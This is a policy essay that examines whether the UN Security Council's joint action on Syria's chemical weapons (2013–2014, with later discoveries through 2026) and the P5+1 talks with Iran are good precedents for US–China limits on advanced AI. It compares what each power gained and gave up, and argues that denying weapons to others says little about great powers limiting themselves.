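# Great powers denying weapons to others and great powers limiting themselves: what Syria and Iran can teach about AI agreements

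## What is the argument, and which institutions does it concern?

Great powers sometimes act together to deny a dangerous weapon to others, and sometimes agree to limit their own weapons. The difference matters for whether the United States and China could agree to limits on advanced artificial intelligence. Two cases of cooperation between rivals seem to suggest that they might. In September 2013 the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed to strip Syria of its chemical weapons, though they had quarrelled over its civil war for two years. Between 2006 and 2015 the same five, with Germany, pressed Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme.

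One argument grants the successes and doubts the inference. It has five steps:

1. The permanent members shared an interest in denying chemical weapons to Syria and nuclear weapons to Iran.
2. Denial cost them none of their own weapons.
3. This partly explains why they succeeded.
4. Limits on advanced AI would bind the United States and China themselves.
5. The successes over Syria and Iran are therefore weak evidence that the two could agree to such limits.

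Denial here means joint action by great powers to keep a weapon or technology from non-state groups or third states, meaning states outside the group that makes and enforces the rule. For example, the nuclear powers practice denial when they promise one another and everyone else not to help any other country build a bomb. Mutual limits are limits that great powers accept on their own weapons or technology in exchange for limits on each other's. For example, the United States and Russia both destroyed their chemical stockpiles under a common treaty.

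The five steps include three kinds of claim. Steps 1 and 2 are historical, and voting records and weapons inventories provide much of the evidence needed to settle them. Step 3 is causal, so it depends on what would have happened if the powers had not shared the interest, or if serving it had required them to give up arms. Steps 4 and 5 are predictions about agreements that nobody has yet concluded.

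The word "partly" in step 3 is important. On the night of the Syria vote, ministers gave different explanations of what had worked. *The situation in the Middle East* (2013), the UN Security Council's record of the debate, shows the American secretary of state, John Kerry, crediting cooperation among the five permanent members, and the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, crediting the threat of military strikes. Neither man was neutral, since both were explaining their own success, but their accounts are compatible. On Iran, Cronberg's *P5+1 Diplomacy on Iran* (2015) puts political will in Washington and Tehran first. By her account, progress began only under Barack Obama, sped up after Iran elected Hassan Rouhani in 2013, and produced results in talks between the United States and Iran that Oman mediated. The six powers had been involved in negotiations since 2006, so an interest they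 had shared all along cannot by itself explain a breakthrough seven years later.

But Cronberg also gives the other powers a role. Because all five permanent members took part, the Council was sure to endorse the deal, and she thinks such members need a stake in an agreement to keep them from spoiling it later. That suggests a modest reading of step 3, in which a shared interest that the powers could serve with little sacrifice kept anyone from blocking the effort, and threats, sanctions and bargaining accounted for much of the rest of the outcome. Some of those other factors might carry over to AI even if an agreement there requires more sacrifice.

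"Weak evidence" in step 5 can also be made fairly exact. Call the two successes E, and call H the hypothesis that the United States and China can agree to limit their own AI. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

P(H|E) / P(¬H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|¬H)] × [P(H) / P(¬H)]

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio in the square brackets, which is how much likelier the successes were if H is true than if it is false. In an invented example, someone starts out giving H a 20 per cent chance. If denial required so little sacrifice that the powers would have succeeded with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.8 if it is false, the ratio is 1.125, and 20 per cent becomes about 22. If denial had required a large sacrifice, so that powers incapable of limiting themselves would have managed it with a probability of only 0.3, and the 0.9 were unchanged, the ratio would be 3 and 20 per cent would become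 about 43. The argument is that the real ratio is close to 1, which does not make Syria and Iran evidence *against* an AI agreement.

### The Security Council and the veto

Both cases ran through the Security Council, whose rules give its permanent members a power no other state has. The United Nations' founding treaty, the Charter, gives the Council fifteen members, of which five are permanent and ten are elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Procedural decisions need nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This clause creates the veto, though the Charter never uses that word. If one permanent member votes against a resolution, it fails even if the other fourteen members support it. An abstention does not block a resolution, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, so a permanent member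 that dislikes a resolution can let it pass without endorsing it. The five permanent members also cannot pass a resolution alone, because they need the votes of at least four elected members.

The legal scholar Van Schaack (2020), in *Imagining justice for Syria*, describes the veto as what the victorious Allies required in return for supporting the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War. The theory was that any serious action to keep the peace would involve these powers anyway, so it should have their consent. A count of vetoes understates the veto's effect because of what she describes as a "pocket veto", where the prospect of a veto changes or stops a draft resolution before anyone votes.

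Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out how the Security Council can coerce states. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may call on the parties to accept provisional measures. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade, transport and communications or breaking diplomatic relations. If it considers these inadequate, Article 42 lets it use air, sea or land forces. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, including members that had no vote.

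A UN Security Council decision can bind a state without being a Chapter VII measure, and the Syrian case shows why states would want that. *Resolution 2118 (2013)*, which all fifteen Council members supported, invoked Article 25 and ordered Syria not to use, produce or keep chemical weapons and to give inspectors unfettered access to any site. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Council that the text did not fall under Chapter VII and allowed no automatic coercion. Paragraph 21 provided for Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply, but the resolution specified none. The Council would have to meet again to choose them, and any permanent member could veto them.

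These rules work much better for denying weapons to others than for mutual limits among the great powers. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement. In votes on enforcement under Chapter VII, a permanent member can block action against any country, including itself if it is the violator. The Council can therefore order Syria to disarm, but it cannot impose such an order on a permanent member without that member's consent.

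When the five do act together, they resemble what diplomats of an earlier age called a concert, in which the leading powers consult and act jointly on matters of order without a common government or a full alliance. A concert can be very narrow. Guatemala's representative welcomed Resolution 2118 as a convergence between Russia and the United States "over one issue", the rejection of chemical weapons. Van Schaack's wider history of the Council and Syria shows that this agreement did not spread to the rest of the war. She counts fourteen Russian vetoes by the time she finished writing, often joined by China, and lists a few areas where the Council acted decisively: the response to chemical weapons, humanitarian initiatives and counter-terrorism.

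### An equal treaty and an unequal one

The Council enforced rules from existing treaties. The Syrian case rested on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Iranian case on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968.

The convention has the same rule for everyone. In Article I, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty* reproduces, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any that it has. Each must declare its holdings within 30 days of the convention's entry into force for it. On suspicion of a breach, parties can ask for a "challenge inspection", and OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body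 in The Hague that carries out the convention.)

This was a real sacrifice for the two largest possessors. OPCW's *Overall Progress with Respect to the Destruction of the Remaining Chemical Weapons* (2013) gives figures for 31 August 2013, ten days after the gas attack near Damascus that set off the Syrian crisis. Russia had destroyed 76 per cent of the 39,967 tonnes it had declared in the most dangerous category, which left roughly 9,500 tonnes. The United States had destroyed almost 90 per cent of the 27,769 tonnes it had declared, which left about 2,850. Syria's stock was smaller: 1,300 tons were later removed from the country, according to *90 Percent Of Global Chemical Weapons Stockpile 'Destroyed'* by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. So when the Security Council ordered Syria to disarm, two of the states giving the order still held more chemical weapons than Syria did.

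Russia and the United States, like Libya, also missed the final extended deadline of 29 April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons (OPCW, 2013). Russia planned to finish in December 2015 and the United States in September 2023, whereas Syria had until the middle of 2014. All of them had the same final obligation, but their schedules were less equal. The great powers did eventually comply, and the United States, the last declared possessor, destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023).

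The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify, and the same five hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A country that first tests a bomb after that date does not qualify, however large its arsenal.

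| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not have the weapon | Every party | Every party except the five nuclear-weapon states |
| Duty on existing weapons | Destroy them | Negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline |
| Who must accept inspection | Every party | Non-nuclear-weapon states, on all their peaceful nuclear material |
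| Passing the weapon on | No party may transfer it to anyone | The five may not transfer it to anyone, or help other states to build it |

The nuclear powers did promise something in return for their privilege. Article IV protects every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties to pursue talks on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. But a promise to negotiate is much looser than an order to destroy weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Understanding the Text of the Treaty* describes the disarmament aim in the preamble as vague and without a clear timeline. Each of the five can also block changes to the treaty, because any amendment needs the votes of all its nuclear-weapon states. This amounts to a second veto, alongside the one each has in the Security Council.

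When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it accepted a rule that already bound the states pressing it. Those states were still denying Syria a weapon, but under a mutual limit they had accepted years before. Iran, by contrast, had joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the permanent members were holding it to a rule from which the treaty exempts them. The convention is a better place to look for a precedent for self-limitation than Resolution 2118. The OPCW decision annexed to the resolution contains a legal disclaimer that it "does not create any precedent for the future". The disclaimer doesn't prevent anyone from drawing lessons, but it shows that the states behind the decision wanted the case to be treated as exceptional.

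### What "giving up nothing" could mean

Summarizing step 2 as the claim that the powers "gave up nothing" would be ambiguous, because that phrase has at least three meanings, and the argument changes depending on which one is meant.

It could mean that the powers surrendered no weapons. This is close to true of Resolution 2118, which required only Syria to disarm. Other states only had to keep their nationals from buying Syrian chemical weapons, withhold help from armed groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, and report violations. Russia and the United States were destroying thousands of tonnes of their own chemical weapons at the time, but the Chemical Weapons Convention required them to do so regardless of Syria.

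It could also mean that the powers lost no money or influence. This is literally false, because Britain announced $3 million for the Syrian operation during the debate and China offered experts and funds, but those sums are trivial for such states. Any serious losses would be things like lost trade with Iran or less influence over an ally, which would not appear in an inventory of weapons.

Or it could mean that the powers closed no future option. A state can keep every weapon it has and still lose the freedom to do something it may later want to do. The opening paragraph of Resolution 2118 treats the use of chemical weapons anywhere as a threat to international peace, with no exception for permanent members. They may have lost little freedom by it, though, because they have vetoes and already had duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

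The choice of meaning matters most at step 4. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train AI systems beyond a certain level of capability. Those systems would not yet exist, so if we count only weapons surrendered, the two countries would be giving up nothing, and the contrast with Syria and Iran would vanish. But they would lose future options, and probably money and influence as well. If we count those losses, we have to count them in Syria and Iran too. The contrast then holds only if the great powers lost little influence and future freedom of action by denying weapons to others, which is considerably harder to establish than that they kept their own weapons.

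## What did the permanent members gain and give up over Syria's chemical weapons?

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a district outside Damascus, and killed more than a thousand people. Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line" a year earlier, and the United States, France and Britain now threatened air strikes. But David Cameron failed to win the House of Commons' support for military action. According to Zanders and Trapp in *Ridding Syria of Chemical Weapons*, this also weakened the French and American calls for it. Obama then postponed a strike and asked Congress to approve one.

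On 9 September John Kerry said in London that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, could avert an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Kerry didn't expect him to do it, but Sergey Lavrov took up the suggestion. Whose idea this was remains disputed. Some of the American and Russian officials interviewed for *Russian-American Cooperation in the Middle East* (Notte 2017), an Oxford thesis, traced it to a conversation between Obama and Vladimir Putin a few days before Kerry spoke.

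The two governments presented a joint framework in Geneva on 14 September, after three days of talks. Countryman (2023), who chaired the working group on removal for the American side, describes the talks in *The Right People and the Right Question*. The American experts estimated that Syria had about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Russians had closer ties to Syria but few details to add, and they accepted the figure. Countryman then asked a military specialist from each side how fast the stock could leave the country. The American said six months and the Russian said twelve, so he proposed nine.

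On 27 September the executive council of the OPCW turned the framework into a decision, and hours later the Security Council made it binding in Resolution 2118. Syria had to destroy its production and mixing equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else by mid-2014. It also had to disclose its research sites, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not mention. The OPCW was to inspect any other site that a member state named, unless its director-general thought the visit unwarranted. UN News (2013) reported that the ban on using or keeping chemical weapons covered every party in Syria, which included the rebels.

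The hardest argument was over how to punish Syria if it cheated. According to Patrick's *On Display in Syria*, Kerry wanted a resolution that would automatically authorise coercion in that case, and Russia refused. An American official told Notte that a reference to Chapter VII "has to be in there, or the deal is off". The compromise included the reference but required a second resolution before any punishment, so Russia could still veto it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Syria resolution at UN* noted at the time that Russia had vetoed three resolutions on Syria since the war began, and most Russia analysts expected it to veto enforcement too.

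Removal began slowly, and by 30 January 2014 Syrian forces had moved less than 5 per cent of the material. American intelligence officials blamed stalling more than logistics. No country would host the destruction work, so the Pentagon installed portable units on an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, to neutralise chemicals with water. Danish and Norwegian vessels collected the chemicals from the port of Latakia. The last declared consignment left Syria in June 2014.

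### The ledger

| | Gained | Gave up in influence, money or military options | Gave up of its own weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Removal of the declared arsenal; a way out of the "red line" | A strike over Ghouta; automatic penalties; most of the money; some of its pressure on Assad | Nothing |
| Russia | No strike on its ally; a veto over punishment; equal standing with Washington | Its ally's weapon of last resort; vehicles and a naval escort | Nothing |
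| China | No strike | An offer of experts and funds | Nothing |
| France | A Council finding that chemical attacks anywhere threaten peace | A strike it had been ready to join | Nothing |
| Britain | The same finding | $3 million; a strike Parliament had already refused to back | Nothing |

The deal added nothing to the permanent members' duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention. South Korea's foreign minister said in the UN Security Council debate that chemical weapons should be eliminated "not just in Syria, but in all other States", though the resolution set destruction dates only for Syria.

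The deal loosened those duties in one respect. The convention's ban on acquiring or transferring chemical weapons would have hindered shipping Syria's abroad for destruction, so the Security Council authorised member states to take them. Zanders and Trapp say that the legal basis for this was the UN Charter, not the convention, and that some members of the OPCW's executive council had reservations.

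The United States gave up a military strike, but it's doubtful how much of a concession that was. Kerry told the Council that the original aim had been to degrade Syria's chemical capability and deter its use, whereas the resolution sought to eliminate it. Zanders and Trapp doubt that bombing would have achieved even the more limited aim, and hitting storage sites could have released toxic clouds. Robert Ford, the American ambassador to Syria, told Notte that the Russian offer arrived like a "deus ex machina". He thought that without it there might well have been no strike and nothing gained from the red line.

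The United States gave up more politically. Inspectors could not work without Syrian guards, engineers and drivers, so the operation made Assad a partner while Washington was demanding that he leave power. When Kerry credited Assad's government with a quick start, the State Department hurried to repeat that Assad had lost all legitimacy. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress early in 2014 that the deal had strengthened Assad's hold on power. The United States also paid most of the costs, including $160 million for destruction aboard the *Cape Ray* and for some of the removal equipment.

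Russia's main loss was its ally's strategic weapon. Zanders and Trapp compare Syria's chemical arsenal to Israel's nuclear weapons, as a last resort if the state's existence were at risk. Russia had to persuade Syria to give that arsenal up. It also sent a ship to protect the convoys and, as Notte records in a later article, more than 130 armoured trucks and personnel carriers. But the deal did not leave Assad weaker in the war he was fighting. Russia sent him more conventional arms while the chemicals were leaving, and Ford told a Senate committee that some of these deliveries were "militarily extremely significant". The Russian government replied that it was fulfilling existing contracts.

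The other three permanent members gained and gave up little. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the Council that force would only bring greater turmoil, so the deal removed the threat of a war China opposed. France's foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, said the resolution met all three of France's demands: a finding that chemical attacks threaten peace, accountability for those responsible, and Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply. It met the third only on paper, because any permanent member could veto those measures.

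All these losses depend on what would have happened otherwise. Russia lost something when Assad gave up his arsenal, compared with a Syria at war and fully armed, but it came out well ahead compared with an American bombing campaign that might have brought Assad down. The threat of force therefore pushed Russia towards a deal and also meant that Russia gave up little by agreeing to it.

### Why Russia agreed in September 2013 and not before

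Notte's thesis allows a test of whether this absence of sacrifice helps to explain the success, because she asks which factors would have been enough to move Russia. Her answer relies heavily on timing. Senator Richard Lugar proposed a joint effort in August 2012, and from late that year officials from the two countries' security councils met several times to compare intelligence on Syria's stockpile and discuss how to neutralise it. Yet through 2012 and much of 2013 the Russian government maintained that Syria's possession of the weapons was no cause for alarm, and it was unwilling to help remove them.

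Disarming Syria would not have required Russia to give up any of its own weapons in either 2012 or 2013, so the lack of sacrifice can't explain why Russia's position changed. The difference after Ghouta was the prospect of an American attack. "We very well knew that they were going to bomb," a Russian ambassador, Veniamin Popov, told Notte. Russian officials feared a regional war and a repeat of Libya, where they had let a Council resolution through in 2011 and the intervention had ended in the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi. Notte concludes that Russia cooperated chiefly to prevent a strike and that proliferation was a secondary concern. She argues that Russia could have acted earlier if the stockpile had been its main worry.

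Her evidence has some weaknesses. She interviewed many of these people in 2016, when American officials had reason to credit their own threat and Russian officials had reason to describe themselves as peacemakers. Ford also thought the odds of a strike were rather small, because Congress was unlikely to support one. But people on both sides said that Russia had taken the threat seriously, and Russia's decision depended on that more than on the actual odds.

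The threat explains the start of the cooperation better than its survival. The removal continued through Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014, when some American officials wanted to end all joint work with Russia. Patrick wrote that winter that Russia was reportedly hurrying Syria to prevent Western action outside the Council, so fear may still have played a part. In her later article, Notte still ranks credible coercion first but adds several other factors.

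One reason the United States and Russia could work together is that their interests coincided on Syria's chemical weapons. Countryman says he could see on the first evening in Geneva that they agreed on this but diverged on the civil war. Neither government wanted extremists to get hold of sarin. Both also had experience from the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States had helped Russia secure and destroy Soviet weapons since the early 1990s. Americans who had worked on the programme joined the talks before Ghouta, and the programme later paid the $160 million for the Syrian operation. The two powers' skill at disarming Syria therefore came partly from their earlier work on reducing their own weapons.

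Personal relations and status also helped. Kerry and Lavrov settled the core of the agreement between themselves, and both wanted it to work. Russian officials cared about being seen as equals, and the Americans learned to use this. One American told Notte that when the removal stalled, a warning that Russia was endangering the "Lavrov-Kerry initiative" would eventually restart it.

Giving up nothing may have been necessary for the permanent members to agree, but it explains only a modest part of the deal, because it was already true during the year when nothing happened. The Geneva talks offer one small sign that a real sacrifice would have caused trouble. The Americans suggested destroying Syria's chemicals in Russian plants built to destroy chemical weapons, partly with American money. The Russians answered that their law forbade importing chemical weapons, and they held to this when the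 Americans pointed out that Putin could probably change the law. Countryman admits that the United States would have faced bureaucratic problems of its own. If neither power was eager to take in someone else's chemicals for a few months, it's hard to imagine either agreeing on a weekend's notice to give up arms it valued. But this is thin evidence, because importing toxic waste and surrendering a weapon are unpopular for different reasons.

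Notte's findings give another reason to doubt that the case carries over to AI. The factor she puts first was a great power's threat to bomb a much weaker state. The United States and China could not threaten each other that way without risking nuclear war.

### What Syria kept

The operation removed only what Syria had declared, and chemical attacks resumed before it was over. On 11 April 2014, while the last consignment was still in the country, an attack on Kafr Zita in northern Syria led to international accusations against the government. Russia called the accusations fabricated. The dispute came to focus on chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that no disarmament plan could have removed from Syria altogether. Syria had, however, promised to give up all its sarin. In April 2017 a nerve agent attack struck the town of Khan Shaykhun.

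In August 2015 the Security Council set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Its seven reports blamed Syrian government forces for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, and it closed. A competing Russian text that November received only four votes, from Russia, China, Bolivia and Kazakhstan. The Council never imposed the Chapter VII measures that Resolution 2118 had promised.

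The work of assigning blame moved to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its members created their own investigation team over Russian objections, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. But they still could not establish what Syria had hidden, and from 2014 onwards the OPCW could not confirm that Assad's declaration was complete.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. By October 2025 they had found evidence of nerve agent at an undeclared site, a finding the UK government called alarming. That month the OPCW's executive council approved faster on-site destruction of any remnants (OPCW 2026). Syria had declared 26 sites in 2013, and by January 2026 the inspectors had information on more than 100 others. The UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports a UN official's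 warning to the Security Council that the work ahead would probably be more complex than the original operation.

The main discovery came in May 2026, when AP (2026) reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, and some of the bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, by Abdulghany, the head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, puts the total at more than 70 munitions, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. Abdulghany calls Syria's 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. He leads an advocacy group and so may not be impartial, but it's difficult to see how a government could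 overlook that much.

On 24 November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that her teams had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The newspaper's Arabic edition adds that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, and that in early November a team found what was probably equipment for producing or using such weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that the new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. On 26 November Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reported for the Syrian state news agency that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification.

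The removal of 1,300 tonnes in 2014 was a real achievement, and these finds are small by comparison, but the weight of a stockpile is a poor guide to its danger. The American experts in Geneva estimated that five to eight kilograms of sarin had killed the victims in Ghouta, less than one part in 100,000 of the declared stock. A government could hand over nearly everything and still keep enough for many such attacks.

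### Did the shared interest end when enforcement threatened Assad?

The 2017 vetoes suggest that it did. Russia let the Council create the investigative body in 2015, then closed it after its reports blamed Assad's forces. However, Russia was already defending Assad against new accusations in the spring of 2014, while it was still helping to remove his declared chemicals. An American official told Notte that Russian statements at the OPCW often sounded like a defence lawyer's.

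Russia and the United States shared an interest in removing Syria's chemical weapons, but not in punishing Assad. Russia wanted to prevent an American strike and get the chemicals out of a war zone, and by the summer of 2014 it had achieved both. Further investigation could only hurt its ally. The United States also wanted Assad held to account, and Resolution 2118 had obscured this difference by promising consequences that any permanent member could block. Denial had worked while Russia only had to press Assad for his own protection.

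Loyalty to Assad explains only part of Russia's later conduct. Notte's later article describes how the quarrels at the OPCW became part of a wider confrontation between Russia and the West, which worsened in 2018 when Britain accused Russian agents of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent. The clearest evidence comes from June 2026, when the Council discussed the newly found munitions. Assad had been out of power for eighteen months, and the new Syrian government was welcoming the inspectors. According to UN News' *Syria*, Russia's delegate still questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said that it had "long ago compromised itself". If Russia's only motive had been to protect Assad, those objections should have ended with his rule. Russia may by then have been defending its own record, since it had spent years rejecting the accusations that the new finds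 support.

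## What did the six powers gain and give up over Iran's nuclear programme?

Negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme took far longer than the three days in Geneva that produced the Syrian deal. In 2002 the world learned that Iran had been building nuclear facilities in secret, and Britain, France and Germany began negotiating with it in 2003. The United States, Russia and China joined them in 2006, when the matter reached the Security Council. Germany had no seat on the Council at the time, but Cronberg notes that it stayed in the talks partly because the Americans found its diplomatic contacts with Iran useful. Diplomats called the group the P5+1, for the Council's five permanent members and Germany.

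The main dispute was over uranium enrichment. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share. Power stations need 3 to 4 per cent and a bomb needs more than 90, but the same centrifuges can produce both. *The Nuclear Deal With Iran* (Arbatov and Sazhin, 2016) explains that accumulating reactor-grade uranium is slow and expensive, while enriching it further to weapons grade is much quicker. A country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

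The NPT does not limit how much uranium a country may enrich, or to what level, as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can monitor it. The six powers were therefore asking Iran for more than the treaty required.

### The sanctions

At first, Russia and China spent several years obstructing attempts to hold Iran to account, writes Richard Nephew, a former American deputy special envoy for Iran, in the Washington Institute's *Leveraging the Gaps in Russia and China's Complex Relations with Iran*. They changed course after Iran refused to negotiate seriously over a package the six powers offered in June 2006. In July the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1696 as a warning, and in December it imposed the first UN sanctions in Resolution 1737. By 2010 it had adopted six resolutions on Iran, four of them with sanctions. But Nephew says Russia and China immediately went back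 to helping Iran by weakening the sanctions, and repeated this pattern for years.

Resolution 1929, adopted in 2010, was the last of the six, and accounts differ on why Russia supported it. Nephew describes a trade. The United States had frozen an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Georgia, Russia openly signalled that it would back the resolution if the agreement were revived, and Obama accepted. Notte, whose thesis also covers this vote, finds little evidence that Russia generally traded its cooperation for concessions. She gives more weight to Iran's behaviour. In her account, Obama's "reset" of relations with Russia came with a sincere offer of talks to Iran, and when Iran's government rejected it, Russia concluded that more pressure was needed. Both accounts could be partly right, since a government that is already leaning towards a vote can still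 ask for something in return. Neither account describes any of the powers giving up weapons of its own as part of the exchange.

The UN sanctions did little damage to Iran's economy and, according to Arbatov and Sazhin, mostly hurt its reputation. The serious damage came from measures that the European Union, the United States and some others adopted on their own from 2010 onwards against Iranian oil exports, banking and shipping. Iran's oil exports fell from 2.4 million barrels a day in January 2012 to barely 1 million by March 2013, and the country lost an average of $35 billion to $50 billion a year. Arbatov and Sazhin consider economic sanctions the most important reason for the eventual agreement. If they are right, joint action by the permanent members explains less of the success than one would think from the Council's votes. The UN resolutions may have made the Western sanctions easier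 to justify, but Russia and China did not take part in the measures that hurt most.

In November 2013, a few months after Rouhani's election, Iran accepted an interim deal. It stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and agreed to get rid of its stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and the six powers released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen assets.

### What Iran accepted

The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed on 14 July 2015. These were its main limits on enrichment:

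| | Before | Under the JCPOA | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10 tons | 300 kilograms | 15 years |
| Fordow, an underground plant | Enrichment to 20 per cent | No enrichment | 15 years |

Iran also had to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak to yield about 1 kilogram a year of plutonium, the other material used to make nuclear bombs, instead of the 10 kilograms the original design would have yielded. Inspectors gained the right to look for undeclared sites as well as check declared ones, and to monitor Iran's production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years.

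Experts measured the agreement's effect by how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 25 kilograms. Arbatov and Sazhin put this at two to three months before the agreement and twelve to fourteen months under it. The extra time would have let other states detect an attempt and respond. But Iran kept the technology, and most of the limits would expire. Arbatov and Sazhin point out that the 5,060 centrifuges the agreement allowed were too few to make fuel for a power station, though enough to make a bomb eventually. They call the number a diplomatic compromise with no economic logic.

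### What the powers paid

The five nuclear powers gave up no warheads under the JCPOA, and Germany had none. In 2010 the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their arsenals, but in a separate treaty, New START. Notte looked for a bargain linking that treaty to Russia's support on Iran and reports little sign of one.

The six powers did pay in other ways.

| | Gained | Gave up while pressing Iran | Gave up through the deal |
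|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A longer warning time; a way to avoid another war | The freeze on nuclear cooperation with Russia | Its nuclear-related sanctions; the demand that Iran stop enriching |
| Russia | A central role in the talks; no war in the Gulf; later sales to Iran | Prompt delivery of S-300 missiles; some reactor business | Iran's dependence on it; some oil revenue |
| China | Safer oil supplies; normal trade with Iran | Some business with Iran | Very little |
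| Britain, France and Germany | A reopened market; an alternative to Russian energy | Oil, banking and shipping business with Iran | Their nuclear-related sanctions |

Of the six powers, Russia had the closest ties to Iran. In the 1990s its nuclear and arms industries badly needed money, and Iran was one of the few customers able to pay. Margoev, in *Dialogue on the Iranian Nuclear Program*, describes how the American government tried to stop the trade altogether. In 1995 the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, secretly promised Vice President Al Gore that Russia would complete its existing arms contracts with Iran by the end of 1999 and sign no more. The promise became public just before the 2000 American election, which embarrassed Russia in Iran. Russia then told the United States that it no longer felt bound by the promise.

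Russia later held back the S-300, an air-defence system that could have helped Iran protect its nuclear sites. It also slowed work on the power reactor it was building at Bushehr. According to Nephew's Washington Institute article, Russia used both delays to manage its relations with the United States. In Margoev's account, the Bushehr delay looks less like a sacrifice, because the project had other problems that Russia was in no hurry to solve until Iran had answered the IAEA's questions. Russia also benefited from American pressure, which led all of Iran's other nuclear energy partners to withdraw and left Russia as the only supplier.

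The 2015 deal itself threatened Russia with a larger loss. Oil and gas made up nearly 70 per cent of Russia's exports in 2013 and provided half of the federal budget, and lifting the sanctions would put more Iranian oil on the market. Oil prices fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, and Arbatov and Sazhin count the expected return of Iranian exports among the causes. Russia supported the deal anyway and helped to solve some of its technical problems, such as what to do with Iran's surplus uranium. So the claim that the powers gave up nothing is false for Russia if it covers money and influence.

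China's losses are harder to measure. Around half of its imported oil came from the Middle East, so it wanted good relations with every government there and no war. A Carnegie Endowment (2011) analysis suggested that Russia and China might back a settlement because it would end the nuclear sanctions and let them return to business as usual with Iran, which implies that they were losing something under the sanctions. But China also helped Iran evade sanctions, which reduced both countries' losses.

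The European powers gave up trade they wanted back. Iran's oil minister claimed that Western oil companies were waiting for the sanctions to end. France also lost influence over the outcome because the United States, Cronberg reports, told its partners little about its direct talks with Iran.

The United States had hardly any trade with Iran to lose, but it gave up its means of pressure and accepted that Iran would keep enriching uranium, which Israel and Saudi Arabia strongly opposed. It also had to defend these concessions at home, and its failure to keep domestic support eventually mattered more than any of the other drawbacks.

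### A common aim and separate agendas

Tabatabai (2015), in *The Divided Front Negotiating with Iran*, written two months before the deal, argues that the six governments were not the united front they liked to describe. She divides them into a Western camp and a camp of Russia and China. All six wanted to prevent a nuclear-armed Iran, but each also had its own political, strategic and economic interests. According to the Belfer Center's summary of her article, France, Russia and the United States did most to shape the talks, while Britain, China and Germany were quieter.

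Russia's agenda fits the first step of the argument least well. Arbatov and Sazhin observe that senior Russian officials explained their support for the deal by the wish to prevent a war in the Gulf and expand cooperation with Iran, and did not mention strengthening the NPT. Notte, however, counts non-proliferation among Russia's real motives in her interpretation of the 2010 vote. The two accounts cover different years. Both suggest that Russia preferred an Iran without nuclear weapons, but they differ over how much it would have given up for that alone.

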